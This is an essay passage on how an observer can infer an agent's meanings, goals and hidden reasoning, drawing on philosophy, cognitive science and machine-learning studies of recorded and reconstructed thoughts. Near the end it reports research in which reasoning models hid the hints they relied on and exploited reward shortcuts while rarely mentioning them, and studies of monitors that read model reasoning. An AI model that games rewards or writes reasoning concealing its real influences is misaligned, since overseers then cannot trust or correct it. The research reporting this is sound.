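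Donald Davidson (1973), in *Radical Interpretation*, emphasises that what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. Suppose White says something in an unknown language just before moving the knight. She may have said, truly, that her queen is in danger or, falsely, that it is safe. The interpreter cannot work out what she believes without knowing what her words mean, or the reverse. Davidson's solution is a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that speakers are consistent and mostly right, and chooses the meanings that make them so. He assumes that the interpreter can tell which sentences a speaker holds true before knowing what they mean.

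The main objection to charity is that it can credit people with knowledge they could not have. If a coffee cup hides the bishop from White, it would be odd to translate her remark as "My queen is in danger" just because that is true. Davidson allows for mistakes that the interpreter can explain, but Richard Grandy proposed making this the central principle. He argued that the interpreter should attribute the beliefs that somebody in the speaker's position would probably have, whether or not they are true.

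David Lewis (1974), in a paper also called *Radical Interpretation*, starts with much more information. He takes as given every physical fact about a person called Karl, including what happens inside his head, and asks what determines Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis proposes several constraints that the answer should satisfy together. Karl should believe and want roughly what his experiences would make reasonable. His actions should serve his desires, given his beliefs. He should also usually try to speak truthfully in his own language. If White has played for years and seen bishops capture queens, these constraints would count against saying that she thinks they can't.

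More than one interpretation might satisfy all the constraints. Lewis replied that this would only show there were more constraints to find, but that assumes there is a single right answer. Even if there is one, his constraints are not a method for finding it, so an observer would need some other way to get the physical facts and search through the possible interpretations.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) shows why it is hard to tell an error from a different rule. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a rule called "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you have calculated so far therefore fits both rules. You now say that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" you have always meant quus, so you should have said 5.

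Kripke grants all the facts about your past behaviour and thoughts, and asks which of them proves the sceptic wrong. Having always been disposed to say 125 doesn't settle whether you should say it, because people are also disposed to make certain mistakes. Similarly, the notebook's 612 − 297 = 312 could be a slip in subtraction or the correct result of a rule that differs from subtraction only in this case. White may have overlooked the bishop, or she may follow a rule of protecting the queen except in this exact position.

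Most observers would reject the strange rules because they are needlessly complicated. Some philosophers object to Kripke on similar grounds, and Lewis suggested that addition is a more natural meaning than quus. Kripke answers that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if some fact could make one of them true. An observer who accepts that there is such a fact can look at how the agent reacts to correction. An agent who made a slip will usually change 312 to 315 when shown the working. This is good evidence, but not proof, because accepting the correction could also be part of a strange enough rule.

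Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske look for the standard of correctness in an agent's history. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan explains a thing's function as what its ancestors did that helped them to be copied. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that fails to pump is defective. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar, so on Millikan's account a dance that sends them to an empty field is wrong. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gives learning a similar role. If an internal state comes to control an animal's behaviour because it reliably occurs when food is present, it acquires the function of indicating food.

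Both theories take this history as given, though an observer of present behaviour may not know it. Even the full history may fit several descriptions of a function. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and in the ponds where its ancestors lived, most such things were flies. When the frog snaps at a pellet, it makes a mistake if its visual signal means "fly", but not if the signal means "small dark moving thing". Millikan would reply that the frog's digestive system needs food, not dark specks, so the signal is about food. Her critics doubt that this reasoning always determines what a signal means.

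### Whether meaning has to come first

Davidson and Lewis both think that meanings and beliefs have to be worked out together. Bayesian inverse planning is a practical method that makes joint inferences of this kind. An observer specifies how an agent with given goals and beliefs would act, then calculates which goals and beliefs would best explain the actions. *AutoToM* (2025) states the assumption behind the method, which is that the agent acts rationally according to the observer's model of it. For one action, a simplified version of the formula in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) is

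$$P(g, b \mid a) \propto P(g)\,P(b)\,P(a \mid b, g), \qquad P(a \mid b, g) \propto e^{-\beta C(a, b, g)}$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $b$ is the agent's belief about the situation, and $a$ is the action. $C$ is the cost, according to $b$, of the best plan that starts with $a$ and reaches $g$. $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent chooses actions with low $C$. When $\beta = 0$, the agent chooses at random, so an observer can learn nothing about its goal from its action.

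In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) combined this method with language. Their system, LIRAS, receives written instructions and pictures of a character moving through a maze to reach one of several gems. The character has to collect keys to open the locked doors in its way. A language model translates the instructions and pictures into a formal description, from which an inverse planner infers the character's goal.

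The researchers used some of the same pictures with different rules. Suppose a character picks up a red key, and one gem is behind a red door and another is behind a blue door. If keys open doors of their own colour, picking up the red key saves four steps for someone who wants the first gem and wastes four for someone who wants the second. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no prior preference, the formula gives an 88 per cent chance that the character wants the gem behind the red door. If the instructions say that a key opens only doors of a different colour, the formula gives the same chance for the gem behind the blue door. An observer who couldn't read the instructions would not know which conclusion to draw.

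Ying and colleagues report that LIRAS matched people's judgements more closely than several larger models that answered directly, including OpenAI's o3. They measured success by agreement with people because these puzzles have no independently correct answer. The results therefore show that the system interprets behaviour much as people do, but they don't show whether either interpretation matches an agent's actual reasoning. LIRAS shows how language can ground an inference about goals, but its language model had learned what words mean before the experiment, so it didn't have to work out an unknown language at the same time.

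The grounding can also include people's relationships. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) found that a model could account for observers' inferences about the goals and costs of people acting together only if it explicitly represented their relationship. The model could also infer the relationship from the people's actions. For example, an observer who saw White leave her queen open to capture in three games in a row might guess that she was playing her granddaughter.

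Jacob and colleagues come closer to inferring meaning and reasoning together in a colour game. A speaker and a listener see the same three colours, and the speaker describes one so that the listener can pick it out. Suppose the target is a bluish purple. If the other colours are green and yellow, "purple" is enough. If one of the others is also purple, a speaker who thinks about how the listener will understand the word may say "blue" instead.

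An observer who saw only the second case could think either that the speaker uses "blue" for a wider range of colours than most people do or that the speaker is reasoning about the listener. The first case helps to distinguish these explanations, because someone who simply called that shade blue would probably do so there too. As long as the colours vary, the observer can therefore use the same set of conversations to learn both what the words mean and how the speaker reasons.

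Jacob and colleagues tried to infer people's reasoning from 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker described a colour to a listener. They trained a network from scratch to connect words with colours, while estimating how many steps ahead the speakers reasoned about their listeners. They inferred that the least successful pairs used words literally and that more successful pairs sometimes reasoned about each other. But including this reasoning in the model only raised its accuracy in identifying the target from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. The inferred reasoning is plausible mainly because it varies with skill as one would expect. The researchers also gave the model the colour the speaker was describing, and assumed a particular form of reasoning about listeners.

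So an observer can start with guesses about both meaning and reasoning and use each to correct the other, without first completing a dictionary. But this works only if the observer can see some of what the signs are about and has some idea of what the speakers are trying to do and how well they do it. If Jacob and colleagues had removed the colours and kept only the words, they would have had a stream of symbols again, and no way to tell an unusual use of "blue" from a considerate one.

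Joint inference also recovers only the kinds of reasoning that the observer's model includes. In the chess game, an observer with all the relevant grounding could be nearly certain that White meant to lose her queen. But White might have calculated the trap at the board or remembered it from a book, and a model that distinguished only between seeing the trap and missing it could not tell which.

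## Experiments with recorded and reconstructed thoughts

Some people expect that a system that predicts human text well enough will have to learn about the thinking behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made the best-known case for this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that to predict a person's next word, a language model has to model "the thoughts in your mind whose shadow is your text output".

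Predicting what someone will say can be harder than saying it. Somebody making up nonsense words can say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" without effort, but a mind that heard the first three words and gave "mongo" a 20 per cent chance of coming next would have to understand the speaker extraordinarily well. In a more ordinary case, an author can easily choose two primes, multiply them, and write the product before the primes, but a predictor that reads the product first has to factorise it to predict the primes. People also make mistakes without trying, while predicting which mistake someone will make takes detailed knowledge of that person.

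These examples show that a predictor can keep improving after it writes as well as a person. They don't show how any actual model works. One reader complained that the title makes a claim about language models, while the argument is only about their training task. Others thought it made little sense to call this task harder than being a human, because a task's difficulty depends on how well one has to do it. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that training to predict text still rewards improvement beyond the human level.

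He also thinks it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking as people do, since their task is so different. An actress can play you convincingly, errors included, without being as error-prone as you are. His argument is therefore about modelling a person's thoughts, which a system might do by reasoning quite differently from that person.

A forum reader of the essay asked how we know that text, the "shadow" of thinking, contains enough information to reconstruct the thoughts. A CT scan can find a tumour, but its resolution is too low to show which gene mutated. Text may be a similarly poor projection of thinking. Someone replied that people had often underestimated what large-scale imitation could do, but admitted to having no decisive argument. The reply also concerns what models can do, so it doesn't fully answer the reader's question, which was partly about what they can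 recover from text.

### What good prediction requires

Let $x$ be a problem, $y$ the answer that somebody writes, and $z$ the thought in between, which nobody records. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

To get the probability of the answer $y$ given $x$, we multiply the chance that the person has each possible thought by the chance that the thought leads to $y$, then add up the results. The record contains only $x$ and $y$, so training on it rewards a model for getting the total right, however the model divides that total among thoughts.

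Suppose the notebook's author works out 7 × 8 either by recalling the answer or by adding up eights. Before seeing the answer, we give recall a probability of 0.9 and repeated addition 0.1. If both methods always give 56, seeing 56 doesn't change these probabilities, and neither would seeing any number of further right answers.

Now suppose that both methods sometimes fail. Recall gives 48 with probability 0.01, perhaps because the author confuses 7 × 8 with 6 × 8. Repeated addition gives 48 with probability 0.05, because it's easy to stop one eight too soon. If the author writes 48, the probability of repeated addition becomes

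$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.36$$

The mistake is informative, but recall is still the more likely explanation. The denominator, 0.014, is the overall chance of seeing 48. A different author who always used recall could write 48 just as often, so no number of single answers of this kind would show which method was used.

Longer texts can help if the author keeps to one method for a whole page. Suppose each method has the same chance of a slip on the next problem as before. After one slip, the chance of another is 0.36 × 0.05 + 0.64 × 0.01, or about 0.024. For the author who always uses recall, it stays at 0.014. A predictor can then do better by tracking the method, which is the kind of pressure Yudkowsky describes. But if the author chooses a method afresh for each problem, the chance stays at 0.014 for both authors and the scan objection holds. A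 predictor could also learn that slips come in clusters without representing methods.

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, ran into this problem while trying to split a trained model's responses into strategies. Their system has the same two parts as the formula: a router chooses a value of $z$ for the problem, and a generator writes a response given the problem and that value. The generator starts as a copy of a model that already predicts the responses, so it can fit them perfectly while ignoring $z$. With the standard training method, the generator mostly ignored $z$, because predicting the text did not require the hidden variable to carry any useful information.

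### Training on recorded thoughts

The problem largely disappears if somebody records $z$. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022), Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues observed that many demonstrations for imitation learning come from computer programs, whose intermediate steps are available. Ordinary behavioural cloning discards these steps. Procedure cloning trains a network to predict them in order and then predict the action.

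In one experiment, the expert solved mazes by breadth-first search. This algorithm explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, and then traces the route back. The researchers saved a map of the visited squares each time the search expanded, and the network learned to turn each map into the next. In a new maze, it drew maps until one showed the way back to its position, then took the move marked there.

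The network trained on these steps succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts on new mazes. Plain behavioural cloning scored 0 per cent on the larger new mazes, although it had nearly always succeeded on its training mazes. Another network received the same search maps but predicted them as a side task, separately from its move. It did better than plain cloning in small mazes but not in large ones. Having the expert's steps was evidently not enough, and the learner did best when it computed its move from them.

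Recorded steps gave a smaller gain in a simulated task where two robot arms had to sweep a pile of particles into two bowls. The recorded thought was only the position of the next target, either the centre of the pile or a bowl. Procedure cloning got 83.9 per cent of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2 per cent for the best earlier method.

For some simple video games, the expert's search was too complicated to record in full. The researchers kept only the best line of play it found, and trained the network to predict the goal first and then the moves, working backwards to the present. The network played well, even in versions of the games with random disturbances that made the expert struggle. But the expert's search had not worked backwards from the goal, so the network learned to play by following steps that the researchers had partly designed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge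 that choosing how to encode an expert's procedure may take trial and error.

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent on demonstrations that included thoughts written in English. The agent moved around a simulated building, looking for objects and opening doors, to follow instructions such as putting one object next to another. At each step, one part of the agent wrote a thought and another part used that thought in choosing an action. Training compared the agent's thoughts and actions with those in the demonstrations.

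Hu and Clune used synthetic thoughts rather than thoughts recorded from people. They took a million demonstrations from a program that solves the tasks with handwritten rules, and translated its internal states into sentences such as "open red door to explore". They also inserted some random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real recordings.

Hu and Clune compared the agent trained on recorded thoughts with a behavioural clone and with a third agent that had almost the same design as the first but was trained without the recorded thoughts. This third agent could still pass signals through the part that would have produced thoughts, but it had to learn what those signals should be without examples. They trained each agent five times and tested it in 512 new buildings. By the end of training, the agent with recorded thoughts had done better than the other two, with a $p$-value of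 0.008 in both comparisons. That is the lowest value the test can give with five runs per agent, so every run with recorded thoughts must have beaten every run of the other two agents. The advantage over the behavioural clone grew as the tasks became less like those in training. The third agent had about as many parameters as the first, so network size can't explain the difference between them.

An early version of the agent got stuck repeating bad plans. During training it had always acted on the solver's perfect thoughts, so it had never practised recovering from its own mistaken thoughts. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually making it rely on its own thoughts. When they supplied the solver's thoughts during testing, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest tasks. Its remaining failures therefore came mostly from poor plans rather than poor execution.

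Both studies predate most of today's reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They remain useful because the researchers knew exactly which steps the expert had taken. They show that recorded steps can help a learner acquire an ability, and that the learner can then produce similar steps on new problems. The programs had supplied the steps, so the learners didn't have to infer hidden thoughts.

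### Whether people can report their thoughts

Hu and Clune hoped that later agents would learn from videos in which people talk while they play or work. A Minecraft player might say "I need to gather wood to build a shelter before nightfall" while walking towards a tree. Whether the remark records the player's thinking depends on how well people can report their thoughts, which psychologists have debated for decades.

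Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everybody denied that it could have mattered.

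In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord and set it swinging, as if by accident. Many of them then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even after persistent questions. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord. This didn't help them, but they said it had given them the idea.

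Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with everyday theories about what usually causes it. A shopper who says she chose the stockings for their quality is giving a plausible reason rather than observing her own mind. As this account predicts, outsiders who imagine being in an experiment often give the same reasons as the people who took part.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, whose work with Newell on the DONALD + GERALD puzzle had relied on such reports, replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can say what they are attending to at the moment without much changing how they think. Their explanations afterwards of why they did something are less reliable, because they may never have noticed the cause or may have forgotten it. On this view, the shoppers' explanations were bad data, but what a person mutters while working out 403 − 198, such as "two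 hundred, two hundred and three, two hundred and five", is good data.

Later research mostly supports this distinction. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task, though it tended to slow them down. Asking people to explain their thoughts did change their performance, usually for the better.

An unchanged score doesn't prove that the reports are accurate. Robert Siegler (1987) checked such reports more directly by studying children's addition. Some children said they had counted up from the larger number, for example "10, 11, 12" for 9 + 3. On those problems, their answer times rose with the size of the smaller number, as this kind of counting requires. On problems where they reported another method, the size of the smaller number predicted their times much less well. The reports therefore gave researchers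 information about the children's methods that the answers alone did not.

Even good reports leave out a lot. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 has no intermediate step to report, and a chess master may see a move without knowing what brought it to mind. People who make videos also talk to entertain or teach their viewers, so their commentary mixes thoughts with the kind of explanations Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. These recordings could still teach an agent useful plans, but they need checking against something else, as Siegler's reports did, before they can be used as evidence of how the speakers reached their decisions.

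### Reconstructing thoughts from finished text

Most writing comes with no commentary, so several groups have tried to make a language model supply the missing thoughts. A forerunner, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2024), trained a model with seven billion parameters to write a short thought after each token (a word or part of one) of ordinary web text. It rewarded thoughts that helped the model predict the words that came next. The model's score rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on school mathematics and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on questions about everyday knowledge, without any training on the test problems. As with the later R1-Zero, the reward favoured thoughts that worked, whether or not anyone had ever had them.

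Quiet-STaR's model wrote its thoughts before seeing the words that followed. More recent methods let a model read the finished text and work backwards.

In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) took 150,000 passages on science and mathematics and another 150,000 from American legal opinions. They asked a language model to write what each passage's author might have been thinking, including recalled facts, decisions and checks for mistakes. They put each invented thought before its passage and continued training a second model on the combined text. For comparison, they trained a copy of the second model on the passages alone.

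The researchers tested both models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The invented thoughts helped most on the hardest questions, where the model trained on science passages with thoughts scored 51.8 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for the one trained without them. Thoughts from the legal passages also improved scores in science. Adding thoughts more than doubled the amount of text, but the advantage remained when the researchers compared the models after equal amounts of training text.

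One of their examples shows how far an invented thought can be from the author's. A textbook states a lemma about three number systems, with $F$ contained in $E$ and $E$ contained in $K$. If a number in $K$ solves a polynomial equation with coefficients in $F$, it also solves one with coefficients in $E$. The textbook's whole proof is that this is immediate from the definitions. In the invented thought, an imagined author recalls the definitions, works through both parts of the lemma, briefly doubts the reasoning and then decides to call the proof trivial. The imagined author also slips, noting that the coefficients belong to $K$ when the proof needs them to belong to $E$. A mathematician who writes "immediate" may well have had none of these thoughts. The passage could still be good training material, because it shows a student why the lemma is true.

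Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, searched for thoughts more systematically. Given a request $x$ and a good piece of writing $y$, they looked for the reasoning trace, or written record of intermediate steps, that satisfies

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, z)$$

A language model first drafts a plan for a piece of writing. It then rewrites the plan one segment at a time, with the finished piece in view, and keeps whichever version gives the piece the lowest perplexity (PPL), meaning the version that makes the piece easiest for a model to predict. The researchers produced 20,000 traces this way, mostly for stories, essays and answers to everyday questions. They trained a small model on these and about 17,000 traces from other models that covered subjects such as mathematics and programming.

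This search looks for the thought that best predicts the text, which may not be the most probable thought. In the multiplication example, it would choose repeated addition, because 48 has a probability of 0.05 given repeated addition and only 0.01 given recall. Yet recall is the more probable thought, at 0.64, because the full calculation also considers how likely the author was to have each thought in the first place. A thought that contained the finished text would predict it best, so Wang and colleagues wrote their instructions to discourage copying.

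Some of the traces cannot be what the author thought. For classic books, the researchers had GPT-4o invent a request that the opening paragraphs might answer. The original writers never received this request, so they could not have planned a reply to it. The instructions also encouraged phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" to make the traces sound more human. When the researchers removed that instruction, the trained model's score for literature and art fell from 70.6 to 62.0. Traces with these phrases seem to be better training material, but the phrases are not evidence that the author hesitated.

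Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, applied the idea to about 300,000 software repositories, the collections of files that make up programs. One simulated programmer read the complete repository, described the task and planned how to create the files. Other simulated programmers planned and wrote the files one at a time, reading earlier files as needed. The researchers replaced the simulated files with the real ones, so every invented history ended in the actual program. In one version they also searched for thoughts that made the real code easier to predict, as Wang and colleagues had done for stories.

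The gains over training on the raw code were small and uneven. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, the score rose from 34.8 to 37.2 per cent, a difference of four problems. The searched version did slightly worse than raw code on school mathematics. On a test of skills needed for software work, it did better than raw code but worse than the version without the search.

A large program is also unlikely to have been written by making an orderly plan and then producing correct files. Programmers write code that fails, change their minds and delete things. Many repositories keep a log of successive changes, and researchers could compare an invented history with it to check whether the files at least appeared in the right order, though they couldn't check the programmers' thoughts this way. Zeng and colleagues' simulated programmers worked from the finished files rather than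 from such a log.

### What the reconstructing model already knew

In each of these studies, one model invented thoughts and another learned from them. The table shows which model invented the thoughts and how they affected one of the main scores.

| Study | Model that invented the thoughts | Model that learned from them | Score without and with the thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishibashi and colleagues | Gemma2-9B-it | Gemma2-9B | 67.3 → 69.1 (MMLU, science passages) |
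| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.7 → 87.5 (HelloBench, creative writing) |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.8 → 37.2 (HumanEval) |

The models that invented the thoughts had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing and been trained to follow instructions, so they could explain a lemma or plan a story before they saw the text in question. A learner may therefore improve because a capable model has passed on some of its own skill (distillation), with the author's text serving mainly as a topic. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) explicitly draws on the model's own knowledge, using a prompt that asks it to insert the reasoning between two parts of a web document, together with "any missing background knowledge".

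This worry applies even to the study by Ishibashi and colleagues, in which the two models were the same size. The inventing model was a version of the learner with extra training, and it already solved 81 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt.

Wang and colleagues' results help to separate the text's contribution from the model's. When they trained on the first drafts of the traces, without searching for ones that fitted the text better, the HelloBench score was 84.5, and most of the gain there came before the search. But on a test of very long writing, training on first drafts raised the score only from 82.9 to 83.2, and the search raised it to 91.3. Fitting the thoughts to the finished text therefore improved the writing, at least according to the language models that judged it.

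A cleaner experiment would have the same model write an equal amount of its own reasoning on the same topics without reading the authors' texts. If learners gained just as much from this reasoning, the texts would have contributed little. Repeating the reconstruction with an inventing model that had never learned from written reasoning would also help, but none of these models comes close to meeting that condition.

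### A useful trace need not be faithful

Higher scores show that a trace helped a learner, which is enough when the goal is to learn to reason. Recovering an agent's own reasoning also requires the trace to be faithful, meaning that it reports the steps that caused the output. Faithfulness is easier to investigate in reasoning models than in human writers, because researchers can change what a model reads and see whether its written reasoning mentions the change.

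Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint was almost certainly the reason. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In Maier's experiment, people who solved the problem after seeing the cord swing mentioned that hint about as rarely.

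In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a shortcut let them earn the reward with a wrong answer. The models learned to use the shortcut in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Training a new model on these traces would teach it reasons that had not produced the answers.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints that were harder to use. When a model had to work through several steps to get an answer from the hint, it nearly always wrote those steps down. In the original experiment, a model could follow a professor's opinion without working anything out, so it didn't need to write the hint down. The original results therefore don't show that written reasoning usually plays no part in reaching the answer.

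*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), a broader study from OpenAI, found that monitors given a model's reasoning detected more misbehaviour than monitors given only its actions. Longer reasoning was generally more revealing. A trace can therefore be good evidence about a model's thinking even if it leaves out some of what influenced the answer.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by writing steps that its answer doesn't depend on. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a known search algorithm and then a route. They could check every step against the algorithm, and they found that the networks sometimes wrote invalid steps followed by a correct route. The researchers then trained other networks on steps from mazes other than the one being solved. These networks solved about as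 many mazes as those trained on the correct steps, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

This seems to conflict with the success of procedure cloning, but the designs differ. Yang and colleagues' network had to derive its move from the last map it drew, so a wrong map would usually have produced a wrong move. A network that writes steps and then a route still has access to the maze while writing the route, so the route need not depend on the steps.

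Hu and Clune's agent chose each action based on both its thought and its surroundings. It usually announced actions such as picking something up before taking them, but that alone could be a coincidence of training. Replacing its thoughts changed what it did, which is better evidence that the thoughts influenced its actions.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) applies a similar test to a model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. A decoder translates these lists into written steps. On about half of the questions, the decoded steps contained every intermediate result of a reference solution in the right order. But the model might have reached its answer some other way, so the researchers also tested it on pairs of questions that differed in one intermediate value. The decoded steps usually changed to the new value, and the answer followed the steps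 far more often than in competing systems. The test requires access to the model's internals.

### Testing recovery on a known algorithm

Nobody can check thoughts invented for a novelist against the novelist's actual thoughts. A method said to recover reasoning from behaviour should therefore be tested on agents whose reasoning the examiners know but keep hidden from the method.

Altabaa and Lafferty ran experiments that come close to this. They trained language models on six kinds of problem, including sorting, addition and finding a path through a grid. For each kind, the training examples followed several strategies, such as different sorting algorithms. They knew which strategy each solution used, but withheld these labels from the system that had to discover the strategies.

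To keep the system from leaving its hidden variable unused, the researchers made it concentrate on the words that were hardest for the original model to predict. They reasoned that a choice of strategy shows up at these words, since many later words are predictable once a solution has begun, for example, to sort a list in a particular way. The hidden variable then came to match the known strategies. When the researchers reused the value behind one solution on another problem of the same kind, the system tended to use the same strategy again. Concentrating on the easiest words instead made the match worse.

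The success is limited because the system, unlike the notebook's reader, saw complete solutions with their working, so it only had to sort visible procedures into groups. Each value of the hidden variable was also just a label for a strategy and did not itself specify the steps. Altabaa and Lafferty say it is an open question whether the method works for less artificial problems.

A harder test would hide the search steps. Suppose the examiners build two maze-solvers. One uses breadth-first search, which always finds a shortest route. The other uses depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another. Both finish searching before they move, and the record shows only the routes they walk. For each maze, the method under test has to give the probability that each algorithm produced the route.

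In a maze with only one route to the goal, the two solvers walk the same way. If each was equally likely to begin with, the right answer is to give each a probability of 50 per cent. The examiners could score each answer by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true algorithm. A method that always said 50 per cent would average −0.69. One that always gave breadth-first search 90 per cent would be right in half of the cases and average −1.20. This score penalises plausible stories that the evidence doesn't support, which a test of the learner's ability to solve mazes would not.

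In a maze with several routes, the depth-first solver will sometimes take a longer one, and a good method should then identify it with certainty. The examiners could also add the time each solver spent before moving, or let the method choose the mazes, and measure how much each kind of evidence helped. They could also ask the method which squares the solver searched and compare the answer with the solver's log. Many different searches can end in the same route, so the route alone is usually not enough to determine every square searched.
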